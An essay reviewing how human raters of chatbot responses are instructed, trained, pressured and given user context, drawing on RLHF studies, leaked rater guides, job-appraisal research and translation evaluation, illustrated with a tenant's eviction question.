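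The deletion test can't be the only one, since some people want only kindness. For example, a woman might write that her husband died of a heart attack last month and that she should have called an ambulance sooner. She hasn't asked a question, and a paragraph on the warning signs of heart attacks would be cruel. "You couldn't have known" may sound hollow to her if she remembers a symptom, and her message doesn't show whether it is true. The chatbot could instead say that people have to decide with what they know at the time, and that things look much clearer afterwards. Raters might like both replies equally, but the second comforts her without making claims about what happened.

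## How raters are instructed and trained

Raters are more likely to notice whether a response fits the user's situation if someone has told them to look for it. Companies that hire raters write instructions for this purpose, and some also test or train people before giving them paid work. Most of these documents are confidential, but a few have been published or leaked.

### OpenAI's instructions in 2022

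OpenAI asked its InstructGPT contractors to make sure responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. In the instructions Ouyang and colleagues published, a helpful response follows the user's intention and helps them with the task. A truthful one is accurate and doesn't mislead. A harmless one causes no physical, psychological or social harm, including through bad real-world advice.

For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness came before helpfulness. A contractor could rank the more helpful response higher only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task wasn't in a high-stakes field such as medicine, law or therapy. If two responses were about equally helpful but had different faults, the one more likely to harm the user ranked lower.

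A contractor who followed these instructions carefully would have had good reason to choose response B for the tenant, even though the excerpt contains no warning about style. OpenAI told contractors to value responses that don't assume facts the user hasn't given, that ask for clarification when a request is confusing, and that don't ramble. Response A assumes that the tenant has to leave, and the exception for very helpful responses doesn't cover legal advice.

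These instructions, however, were for the final evaluations. The contractors who produced the training data put helpfulness above truth and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they cared most about truth and harmlessness, but that putting these first in training would have required difficult decisions, such as when a model should refuse a request. The reward model therefore learned from people who followed a different order of priorities from those whose ratings produced the published results.

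For borderline cases, OpenAI told contractors to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which brings in the rater's own taste. Lambert's *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023) went further and defined "helpful" as whichever answer the rater personally found more useful. Climate Policy Radar's *Annotation Guidebook for Generative AI Data Labelling* likewise describes overall quality as the rater's "subjective measure". A rater who likes warm, tidy answers can choose them and still fully comply with such instructions.

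Researchers can also ask raters to set their own taste aside. For *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six raters compared answers to coding prompts and judged which better served a person described on the screen. They were told not to judge correctness, so this kind of rating would need a separate check of whether the code worked.

Even the rule for ties can let style influence ratings. OpenAI encouraged ties between responses of similar quality and left them out of the reward model's training. Lambert's raters used a scale from 1 to 8, with 4 and 5 for near-ties, so they had to lean slightly towards one response even when they thought the two were equal. A friendlier opening or a neater layout could easily decide which one they picked.

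Besides giving raters instructions, OpenAI tested candidates before hiring them. Candidates ranked responses, flagged sensitive text and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements and a writing score of 6 out of 7. The people they hired went through an introduction to the project and could ask questions in a shared chat room. All 19 contractors who answered a later survey agreed that the instructions were clear.

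The screening probably didn't make the contractors more consistent. The second group, who hadn't taken the test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. Screening may still have improved the judgements in ways that agreement doesn't measure, particularly on sensitive subjects.

### Project Lily

OpenAI's more recent instructions emphasize tone much more. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents from a project in which hundreds of contractors review ChatGPT's responses to real users. A reviewer first reads the user's message, sometimes with the whole conversation and a summary of ChatGPT's memory of the user. The reviewer then summarizes what they think the user wants, and rates and critiques several responses. According to one guide, an excellent response reflects the user's intent, gives accurate help and has a style that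 is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

Writing the summary first is sensible because the reviewer has to decide what the user needs before judging how well each response provides it. But the summary can misstate that need. A reviewer who writes "wants help moving out by Friday" will probably still prefer response A, while one who writes "wants to know what to do about the landlord's deadline" is more likely to notice that packing advice isn't enough.

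Reviewers also check for condescension, emojis, sycophancy and too much "AI-speak", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which summarizes Cox's reporting. The rules forbid ChatGPT from posing as a person. It may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to…" or "I know what that's like". Claiming to share the user's feelings, as the last phrase does, had no clear effect on usefulness ratings in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues.

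The guides include tone as a criterion and let the reviewer judge how much warmth is appropriate. That should help with a response that gushes over a request for a spreadsheet formula. It helps less in the tenant's case, because a reviewer could fairly decide that the sympathy in response A is appropriate, and judging tone won't help the reviewer notice the missing question about the deadline.

These reviewers might also miss a false statement about eviction law. Tech Times UK reports that they flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy, which suggests that other teams do. One person described the work as "very rote" and said that the rules keep changing and often conflict.

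There seems to be no published test of whether guides like these reduce style bias, though one wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could collect pairs of responses that differ only in style, give the guide to a random half of the raters, and compare how much style affects each half's choices. They would also need pairs in which the added style helps the user, because otherwise a guide that led raters to ignore all warmth would look like a success.

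The nearest evidence comes from a study by Hosking and colleagues, in which one group of crowdworkers gave responses only an overall score and another group also checked them for specific errors. The second group's overall scores were more closely related to the errors, so asking raters to check for something does make it count for more. But crowdworkers in the same study who were told to look for factual errors still missed most of those in assertive responses, so raters can pay attention to accuracy and still lack the knowledge to judge it.

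### Warnings and worked examples

Most research on training raters comes from job appraisal, where managers score their staff. Two studies of workplace ratings attributed 58% and 72% of the variation in scores to the peculiarities of individual raters, and attempts to reduce these peculiarities have often had little effect.

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, combined the results of earlier studies and compared four kinds of training:

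| Training | What raters learn |
|---|---|
| Rater error training | Which common mistakes to avoid, such as halo and leniency (scoring everyone too high) |
| Performance dimension training | What each quality means |
| Behavioural observation training | How to notice and remember what people actually do |
| Frame-of-reference training | How to apply a shared standard, through practice on examples with agreed scores |

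Warnings are the easiest of these to give, and they can reduce halo and leniency, but in experiments in the 1970s and 1980s they had almost no effect on accuracy. Both can happen because researchers often detect halo by how similar a rater's scores are across different qualities, and a rater can make the scores less similar without making them more correct.

Suppose a rater tends to give a good response the same score for everything, and then hears a warning about halo. These scores are invented:

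| | Accuracy | Completeness | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed score | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Rater before the warning | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Rater after the warning | 6 | 3 | 5 |

After the warning, the scores vary more, so they show less sign of halo, but their total error rises from one point to three. The response was good in all three respects, and the rater invented differences to avoid looking biased.

A warning about style could backfire in the same way. A rater who is told that warmth is misleading might start to mark warm responses down. If they compared response B with and without the sentence about having nowhere to sleep on Saturday, they might choose the colder version, although the other would be better for the tenant. The bias towards warmth would fall, but the ratings would reflect fit less accurately.

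According to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024), Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 because warnings had produced inconsistent results. Trainers give raters a shared standard for good and poor performance on each quality. Raters typically score sample performances, then compare their scores with those that experts agreed on and hear the experts' reasons.

Frame-of-reference training works better. *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training* (Woehr, 1994) found in an experiment with 174 trained participants that it made ratings more accurate. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) reached the same conclusion from more than four times as many studies as a separate 1994 review had included.

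Roch and colleagues also found that the training improved some kinds of accuracy more than others. One of the most improved was differential accuracy as the psychologist Borman defined it, which is roughly how well a rater ranks people on each quality. This is encouraging for chatbot ratings, because raters making a pairwise comparison only have to rank two responses.

Practice seems to matter most. An experiment that separated the components of the training found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and that feedback on them increased the improvement. The explanations made raters agree more but did not further improve their accuracy. If the same is true of chatbot ratings, a company that sends its raters a long guide and no exercises may make them agree more without making them much more accurate.

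The results may not carry over in full to rating chatbots. Woehr expected the training to work partly by helping raters remember what they had seen, but chatbot raters have the text on the screen, while managers usually score employees from memory. Appraisal also tends to involve a few qualities in a single job, while a chatbot rater may judge answers about an eviction, a bread recipe and a tax form within an hour. A complete answer looks different each time, so a few worked examples can't cover the range.

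Accuracy in this research generally means closeness to the experts' scores, so if the experts overvalue confident prose, the training will teach raters to do the same. The pairs in the study by Lee and colleagues showed that discussion alone won't prevent this.

Some AI training companies already recommend parts of the method. Mercor's *Write great instructions* advises clients to give experts a checklist, definitions of key terms, and examples of both ideal responses and common errors. As an illustration, it defines a term this way: "Positive sentiment = friendly tone, helpful response". A rater who used this definition would score friendliness and helpfulness as one quality, so the halo effect would be built into the instructions.

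### The tenant as a training item

Suppose a company wants to turn the tenant's question into a training example. Two housing advisers score both responses separately, discuss their differences and write down their reasons. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreed scores might be:

| Quality | Response A | Response B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 2 | 5 | A assumes that the tenant has to leave. B asks for facts that could settle this, but doesn't tell the tenant where to get help before Friday. |
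| Accuracy | 5 | 6 | A's packing advice is sound, but it implies that the deadline is binding. B claims little, and what it claims is right. |
| Tone | 6 | 4 | A acknowledges a stressful week. B is civil but abrupt. |
| Overall | 2 | 5 | Following A could cost the tenant their home. |

Now suppose a trainee gives response A the higher overall score and explains, "It's kinder and gives the tenant a clear plan." The trainer might reply:

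> You're right that A is kinder, and we scored its tone higher too. Its plan is clear, but it is only useful if the tenant has to leave, and nothing in the message shows that they do. Before you choose, write down what each response assumes, then ask what happens to the user if that assumption is wrong. Here, the tenant could leave a home they had a right to stay in. Only B asks whether they have to leave, and that matters more than the difference in tone.

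The trainer agrees with the trainee about tone and corrects only how the trainee got from tone to the overall score. The shorter instruction "Don't be swayed by sympathy" would have told the trainee only to distrust sympathy. The question about assumptions also works for other messages, including the one about a sore back from someone who takes warfarin.

A trainee who sees only this item might conclude that the short, plain response is always better. The company could prevent this by adding two close variants. In one, the tenant says that they have a new flat and have agreed to leave by Friday, so response A is better. In the other, both responses are versions of B, and the one with the sentence about Saturday night is better. A trainee who always picks the warmer response will fail the original item, and one who always picks the plainer response will fail both variants.

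A trainee who guesses still has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right, so a real test would need more items. It should also include new subjects, such as the pension withdrawal, to check that trainees have learned to look for hidden assumptions rather than memorized the answer about landlords.

An item like this costs far more than a paragraph of instructions because the company has to pay people who know housing law to agree on the answer. It also has to replace the item when the law or its own rules change. A job appraisal study with small samples provides some evidence that more general training materials can also improve accuracy.

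### Deadlines and unfamiliar subjects

Raters need enough time to apply their training. In 2025 the Guardian interviewed ten current and former raters who had worked on Google's AI products through a contractor, GlobalLogic (article reproduced in Casilli (2025), *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*). One rater said her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, although she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each.

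Suppose such a task has two responses, each with 20 factual claims. Reading them takes about four minutes, which leaves eleven minutes to check 40 claims, or less than 17 seconds per claim. That isn't enough time to look up something like a notice period, so the rater has to take most of the claims on trust.

Another rater, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, started work after less than a week of training. Her managers at first told her that quality mattered more than quantity, but soon reprimanded her for taking too long. Two months later, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

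Pay can have the same effect as a timer. An undercover reporter for De Groene Amsterdammer's *Heeaal leuk mensen Haha* (2025) found that the platform Outlier paid 30 dollars an hour for tasks that took up to twenty minutes, and that the rate fell by half for anyone who took longer. Even if the lower rate applied only to the extra time, ten more minutes of checking would earn 2.50 dollars instead of 5. A rater who follows the instructions carefully therefore earns less per hour than one who goes with a first impression.

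Many raters also have to judge subjects they don't know. Google used to let raters of its Gemini chatbot skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, including medical ones. According to the Guardian, it ended this in December 2024 and told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. In a medical answer, a layperson may understand little beyond the wording, layout and tone. The rule therefore pushes raters towards these surface qualities, whereas a careful rating guide would be written to limit how much they count.

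One rater said that several times a day he had to check the accuracy of answers to questions he wasn't qualified to handle. Recent questions included one on astrophysics and one on mathematics. Jackson-Artis had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. She told the Guardian that she pictured someone sitting in a car after their diagnosis and searching for what she was editing.

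Google said that the ratings are one of many measures it combines to assess how well its systems work, and that they don't directly affect its models. The ten raters may be unusually dissatisfied, since people with complaints have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the reported time limits and the rule about skipping would apply to satisfied raters too.

When two of these raters disagreed, they had to meet to resolve it. One of them said the more domineering person "bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli told the newspaper that people with more motivation or cultural capital may sway such decisions. The company's data would then record agreement, although neither rater had become more accurate. In frame-of-reference training, both raters would compare their answers with a third answer and the reasons for it.

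Raters' written reasons are useful only if they are the raters' own. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person essay about training AI, describes having to score responses from 1 to 5 and justify each score. A project manager encouraged the raters to copy their justifications word for word from the scoring guide. A trainer who read those justifications couldn't have learned why a rater chose a score, or corrected a mistake like the trainee's.

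In Santhanam and Shaikh's (2019) *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, crowdworkers who had never rated chatbots before mostly agreed with one another more than those who had. The study had them score chatbot responses for readability and coherence, with 40 people for each of four rating methods. Those who finished faster than average also often agreed more than those who took longer.

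The newcomers' groups and the faster groups were also larger, which can by itself raise this kind of agreement score. The study measured agreement but not accuracy. Still, the result gives companies no reason to assume that experience can replace training.

### Raters who use AI

Some raters deal with the pressure by giving the work to a chatbot. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, who all said they weren't allowed to use AI. Two said people had lost their jobs for it. One admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared what appeared to be their own termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox it immediately removes anyone it catches using AI.

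A fourth contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either choose at random or deliberately pick the worst response. A few such raters would weaken the overall preference for better responses but need not reverse it. Suppose careful raters choose the better of two responses 65% of the time. If one rater in ten chooses at random, the overall figure falls to 63.5%. If that rater always picks the worse response, it falls to 58.5%.

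Raters who rely on chatbots can do a different kind of harm, because their errors may all favor the same kind of response. In Soumik's study, people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while the AI judge that favored formatting most chose it 97% of the time. If one rater in ten handed the work to a judge like that, the formatted version's share would rise to 61%. The company would then overestimate how much people prefer formatting.

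Companies have trouble catching these raters. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, contractors who review other contractors' work must not use AI detectors, because the tools are unreliable. They must judge the overall pattern and not reveal why they suspect someone. The signs they look for include repetitive words, certain punctuation and finishing very quickly. Speed is hard to interpret, because raters who work slowly may earn less or be reprimanded.

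Attention checks don't solve the problem either. A planted response to the wrong question, like those Hosking and colleagues used, would catch a rater who chooses at random, but a chatbot would easily spot it. A company could ask raters to explain some of their choices in a live conversation, which would be harder to fake but would leave less time for ratings.

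## Telling raters about the user's circumstances

Even a careful, well-trained rater can't account for facts they haven't been given. A rater who doesn't know whether the person asking about coffee has high blood pressure can't tell which of two answers suits that person. The rater still has to choose, and may pick the answer that reads better because that is easy to judge. More time wouldn't help, because the rater can't look up a stranger's blood pressure.

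### How often the facts are missing

Malaviya and colleagues sampled 3,580 queries from Chatbot Arena and four other collections that researchers use to compare models. They had GPT-4o sort the queries into types, and a query could belong to more than one:

| Type of query | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" | 76% |
| Closed-ended | "What is the capital of France?" | 27% |
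| Subjective | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" | 19% |
| Incomplete | "What is the best team in the league?" | 18% |
| Ambiguous | "What is a transformer?" | 2% |

The 76% figure is too high as a measure of the problem. A chatbot can often give a decent answer to an open-ended question without knowing who asked, although the right length and difficulty depend on the reader. It can't reliably answer an incomplete question, like the tenant's, until someone supplies the missing fact. The researchers also had three AI models judge which queries needed more context, and all three agreed that 1,881 of them, or 53%, did.

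### An experiment with invented answers

To supply the missing context for those 1,881 queries, the researchers had AI models write about nine follow-up questions per query, each with a set of possible answers. For a query about making a first pumpkin pie, the questions might cover dietary restrictions, the number of servings and the time available. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each question so that the answers together described a single consistent user.

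The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, neither the chatbots nor the raters saw this context; in the second, only the raters did; and in the third, both did. The researchers tested three pairs of neighbouring models from Chatbot Arena's leaderboard. For every pair and condition, three crowdworkers judged the responses to each of 100 queries, for a total of 2,700 ratings. The raters had practised with feedback and could skip unfamiliar topics.

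| Models compared | Who saw the context | Agreement | First model won | Second model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Nobody | 71% | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| | Raters | 75% | 41% | 51% | 9% |
| | Raters and chatbots | 76% | 53% | 33% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 | Nobody | 66% | 59% | 38% | 4% |
| | Raters | 71% | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| | Raters and chatbots | 75% | 56% | 24% | 20% |
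| Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 | Nobody | 71% | 39% | 54% | 7% |
| | Raters | 74% | 37% | 50% | 13% |
| | Raters and chatbots | 74% | 49% | 34% | 16% |

Agreement here is the average share of the three raters who gave the most common verdict. It rose by about 3 to 9 percentage points with context, but the rise was statistically significant only for Claude and Llama, and only when the chatbots were given the context too. The measure makes agreement look high, because three people guessing between two responses would average 75%, since at least two of them always agree. If they also chose a tie as often as either response, they would average 63%. So the raters still disagreed a great deal, with or without context.

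Raters also explained their choices in writing. GPT-4o sorted these explanations into surface reasons, such as style, clarity, tone and length, and content reasons, such as relevance and correctness. With context, the share of surface reasons fell by about 5 to 7 percentage points for people and AI judges together.

### Context or checklist?

The drop in surface reasons is welcome, but context may not have caused all of it. Before making their overall choice, raters who saw the context had to mark whether each response met each of the user's requirements. The other raters made their overall choice without this step. Hosking and colleagues found that errors counted for more in overall scores when raters had to check for them, so the checklist could have had a similar effect here. A fourth group that saw the context but had no checklist would have helped to separate the effect of the context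 from that of the checklist.

GPT-4o may also have sorted some of the raters' reasons inconsistently. Some of the follow-up questions asked how long the user wanted the answer to be, or whether they preferred numbered steps. If the user wanted a short answer, a rater who praises one for being short is judging fit, but GPT-4o could have filed that reason under either length or meeting the user's requirements. A rater can also choose the friendlier response first and look for a respectable reason afterwards.

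The votes are more informative. Raters preferred Gemini to GPT-4o when no one had the user's context, and GPT-4o when both the raters and the models had it. When only the raters had it, they still preferred Gemini. The preference changed only when the models wrote new responses using the context, which suggests that GPT-4o made better use of it. This doesn't show that the raters had misjudged the original responses. Gemma and Jamba followed the same pattern, while Claude led throughout. Gemini's original percentage corresponds to 40 wins against 33, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

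AI judges reacted much more strongly. In all three pairs, their favourite changed when they saw the context, although the responses were the same. But their instructions told them to choose the response that met more of the user's requirements, so they may just have counted the requirements each response met.

When human raters were told about the user's circumstances, the clearest change in their judgments of the same responses was a rise in ties, from 4% to 18% between Claude and Llama and from 7% to 13% between Gemma and Jamba. This makes sense if neither chatbot had tailored its response to a particular user. Two ordinary pumpkin pie recipes are equally useless to a vegan, and a rater who knows the user is vegan can call them a tie. Telling only the raters about the user should matter more when the two responses make different assumptions, as the two responses to the tenant do.

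### How much a rater should read

A rater can also have too much context. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) used 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Crowdworkers judged a single reply from each conversation after seeing none, some or all of what came before it. Some judged relevance (whether the recommended film matched the request). Others judged how useful the reply was after also seeing what the film seeker wrote next.

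Raters who saw none of the earlier conversation rated replies more favourably on both qualities. The researchers attribute this to the raters having no evidence against the reply. If the film seeker had already mentioned seeing a film, only a rater who had read that message could object to the reply recommending it. Missing context may therefore inflate absolute scores in general, as well as give style more influence. In a pairwise comparison, both responses may benefit equally from the missing context, so the inflation should matter less.

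The researchers also tried three short substitutes for the conversation. The table shows how well raters agreed, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| What raters saw besides the reply | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier messages | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Some earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
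| The film seeker's original request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4's summary of the conversation | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the seeker wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Raters agreed more on relevance when they saw more of the conversation, but they agreed less on usefulness when they saw all of it. The conversation sometimes gave conflicting evidence. For example, a reply might repeat a film the seeker had already mentioned, and the seeker might then say they would watch it. One rater could call that reply useless and another a success.

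Showing raters the original request worked best, and they could read it in seconds. GPT-4's version of the same information was no better than showing them nothing. Raters also complained that the summaries left out the film seeker's emotions, which would be a serious loss in a conversation about bereavement.

This was a small, exploratory study, and film seekers' needs are unusually easy to summarize because they tend to state their preference early and stick to it. A tenant, by contrast, might not mention a court order until the fourth message. Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the film seekers themselves, so they couldn't show which kind of context made judgements more accurate. They suspect that raters who saw only the original request sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

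### Users with more to lose

Kempermann and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to score the safety of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No human rater scored the advice, but the researchers recruited professionals with experience in healthcare or financial advice to write the user profiles. These profiles described hypothetical clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, including details such as their income and debts.

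Showing the judge the client's profile lowered the score by two points only for highly vulnerable clients. For clients of low vulnerability, the score stayed at about 5 or rose towards 6. For those of medium vulnerability, it fell by about a point for health advice and hardly changed for financial advice. Without the profile, the judge apparently scores advice as if the client were of medium vulnerability, so it is a little too strict about advice for clients of low vulnerability and much too lenient about advice for highly vulnerable ones.

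The researchers tested whether users could close this gap by explaining their circumstances in the question. They added one, three or five facts to each question and collected new answers. One version started with the facts that regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention, and the other with the facts that professionals considered most important. With these additions, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the scores the judge gave without the profile.

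Which facts came first made no significant difference, probably because the two lists were so similar. For health questions, the lists shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts. This suggests that users know which facts an adviser would want, at least when they are given a list of 14 to rank. Worried users writing their own prompts may forget to mention half of them.

A human rater who sees only the question is probably in much the same position as the judge without a profile. But the study can't confirm this, or show that the lower scores were right. A description of someone poor, ill and isolated might make a judge score any advice lower, including advice that would help. Nobody compared the scores with professionals' judgements or tracked what happened to people who took the advice.

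AI judges may also fail to use context when they should. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI judges that decide whether a request is safe. The judges became more accurate when given explanations of unfamiliar slang and recent events, but they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the safety rules conflicted with what they had learned in training. Judging safety is different from rating advice for a particular client, but these results are a reason to repeat the profile experiment with human raters.

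### Two more facts about the tenant

In the tenant's case, two more facts would change the verdict twice. The first is that a court has ordered the tenant to leave by Friday. The second is that the court sent its letters to an old address, so the tenant learned about the case only this week. A rater who understands housing law might score the two responses like this:

| What the rater knows | Response A | Response B | Reason |
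|---|---|---|---|
| The message alone | 2 | 5 | These are the overall scores from the training example. |
| The message and the court order | 5 | 3 | The tenant probably does have to leave, and A helps with the move. B's question about the landlord's notice comes too late. |
| The message, the court order and the lost letters | 3 | 4 | In many places the tenant could ask the court to reopen the case. B at least says to check before leaving, but neither response mentions the court. |

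A rater who knew only about the court order would choose response A and feel well informed. Partial context can therefore lead raters to a worse choice than no context, especially if the person who selects the facts doesn't know which ones matter.

The chatbot had been given neither fact, so a company that trained a model on many ratings like those in the second row would reward it for assuming that tenants have to leave. That assumption would harm tenants who have no court order against them. The company could instead have raters judge the same two responses for several tenants and average the scores. A response that asks the right question should do reasonably well for most tenants, while one that guesses will do well for some and badly for others. Malaviya and colleagues used only one set of answers for each query in their main experiment, so each verdict depended on the user that GPT-4o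 happened to describe.

Raters also need to know what information the chatbot had. If the tenant had mentioned the court order and the lost letters, response B would deserve a lower score because its question about the landlord's notice would waste the tenant's limited time.

### Invented users and real ones

Invented context is easy to produce and reveals no real user's private information, but it may not match the people who ask the questions. Malaviya and colleagues had 251 people check the context for a sample of queries. A majority of the checkers considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic, though realistic answers may not be common ones.

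Suppose answer X about coffee includes a warning about blood pressure and answer Y doesn't. Raters choose X in 80% of comparisons when the user has high blood pressure and in 40% when the user doesn't. If half of the invented users have high blood pressure, raters choose X 60% of the time overall. If only one in ten of the people who actually ask has it, raters would choose X just 44% of the time, and Y would be the better default. Each invented user is believable, but too many of them have high blood pressure, which skews the overall result toward X.

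Research on simulated users points to the same weakness. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) notes that people who check simulated conversations one at a time can miss patterns that appear only across many of them. The researchers drew on 1,000 real conversations in 16 areas and had simulated users attempt the same tasks. They concluded that simulation can make chatbots look more capable than they are. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed experiments that used invented profiles and found that the profiles poorly reflected real populations and how people use chatbots.

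A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot endangers very vulnerable people has to include more of them than a random sample would. The results describe the risk to that group, so the researcher shouldn't average them into a score for everyone.

Leaving out the user's circumstances doesn't make a rating neutral either, because the chatbot's answer will still suit some users better than others. In a separate analysis by Malaviya and colleagues, GPT-4o's default answers best suited Western users, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults, according to an AI judge. The judge's ratings matched people's fairly well for age (a correlation of 0.65) but poorly for income (0.28), so the finding about income is tentative. A rater who has to imagine the user may well picture someone like these users.

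### The privacy cost

Giving raters a real user's context avoids the need to invent a user, but it shows strangers details of someone's life. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI already gives its Project Lily reviewers memory summaries, which sometimes show roughly where a user lives. Reviewers don't see usernames, and OpenAI runs the text through a filter that removes personal information. But OpenAI warns in its description of the filter that it can miss uncommon identifiers, and the company acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through.

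Four Meta contractors told Business Insider that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies, according to Smith's (2025) *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*. The Hans India's *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data* reports that in some cases Meta itself supplied users' names, locations and hobbies to help the chatbot personalize its replies. Raters could hardly judge personalized replies without such information. Meta told Smith that it limits what contractors see, but that those working on personalization may access some personal information.

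Removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), researchers deleted users' explicit statements about themselves and filtered out names. An AI model could still infer users' country and gender from the remaining text, with accuracy scores of 0.86 and 0.76 out of 1. It usually settled on an answer within the first 5% of a user's messages.

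In a smaller case study, *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), researchers masked the names, email addresses and file paths in 30 ChatGPT conversations and had an AI agent look for clues to the writers' identities. The agent correctly named a member of the researchers' own group in one case that they could confirm. One confirmed case from a group of at most 12 people shows that such identification is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

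In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient couldn't identify them. Constantin argues that OpenAI therefore isn't exempt just because its contractors don't know who wrote a prompt. Anthropic says it uses human review only for users who have turned on a setting that allows it. Asking permission is fairer to users, but those who agree may have less sensitive problems than those who refuse. If so, the real conversations that raters see wouldn't be representative.

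A company can expose less of the user's information by showing raters only the facts that could change their verdict. The film study suggests that a short extract can be enough, and users who rate their own conversations don't need one. But someone has to read the whole conversation to choose the extract, and GPT-4's descriptions of what the film seeker wanted worked no better than showing raters no context.

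A rater would need to know about the tenant's court order and lost letters, but not the tenant's name, street or landlord. But where eviction cases are public, the Friday deadline and the name of a small town might be enough to find the tenant in the court's records.

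## Dividing the judgement and checking the facts

A rater who knows the user's circumstances can still answer "Which response is better?" from a general impression. One remedy is to ask narrower questions whose answers don't depend on how well the response is written, such as whether it asks where the tenant lives. A fixed rule then combines the answers into a score.

### Fluency and adequacy in translation

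Machine translation evaluators have divided the judgement since at least 1966, when a US report proposed separate scores for intelligibility and fidelity. Later researchers called these fluency, or how naturally the text reads, and adequacy, or how much of the original meaning survives. If a lease says the landlord may not enter without notice and the translation says the landlord may, the translation is still fluent, and a reader who doesn't know the original language can't tell that it is wrong.

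Separate scales help only if raters judge the two qualities separately. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 study in which fluency scores closely followed adequacy scores. Better systems may do better at both, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern.

Freitag and colleagues, who worked at Google, divided the judgement further. Professional translators marked every error they found in a passage, up to five, and recorded its type and severity. A minor error added 1 point to the passage's score, a major one 5, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A passage with one major mistranslation and two awkward phrases, both minor, therefore scored 7, and lower scores were better.

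The researchers compared the results with rankings from WMT, an annual translation competition, and with overall scores that they collected from crowdworkers and from other professionals. The table shows where five of the Chinese-to-English translations ranked:

| Translation | WMT crowdworkers, overall score | Google's crowdworkers, overall score | Professionals, overall score | Professionals, marking errors |
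|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human translator | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| DeepMind | 6 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The competition's crowdworkers ranked the human translator last of nine, while the professionals who marked errors ranked the same translator second of ten. The two rankings were negatively correlated.

Professionals who gave a single overall score from 0 to 6 produced almost the same ranking as the error marking did, so expertise apparently mattered more than the form of the question. The competition's crowdworkers were also at a disadvantage because they compared each translation with an English reference text instead of the Chinese original. Still, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes earlier work involving 11 languages in which crowdworkers rated both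 fluency and adequacy more generously than professionals did. Its explanation is that people without training in translation miss subtle differences.

Error marking affects the scores of single passages more than the ranking of systems. The professionals ranked the systems in the same order with both methods, but the two sets of scores correlated at only about 0.5 on individual passages. The choice of method may therefore matter more in RLHF, which trains on individual judgements, than on a leaderboard, which averages thousands of them.

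Marking each error also settles how much it should count. In the English-to-German translations, professionals rated 24% of accuracy errors as major, compared with 2% of fluency errors. A rater who gives one overall score has to decide how many awkward phrases are as bad as one mistranslation, and another rater may decide differently.

### Labelling what a chatbot does

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, applied the idea to chatbots. In their method, ABC-Eval, raters read a conversation and answer yes-or-no questions about each of the chatbot's turns, such as whether the turn ignores what the user just said, contradicts something the chatbot said earlier, or gets a fact wrong. A chatbot that ignores the user in 3 of its 30 turns scores 10% for that behaviour.

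To test the method, the researchers had students hold 400 conversations with four chatbots and rate each one. Paid raters then judged the same conversations in four ways: by applying the yes-or-no labels, by scoring each turn from 1 to 5, by scoring the whole conversation from 1 to 5, and by comparing pairs of conversations. The raters agreed more closely on most of the labels than on most of the scores and comparisons. The labels were also the best predictors of the students' ratings, and the comparisons were the worst.

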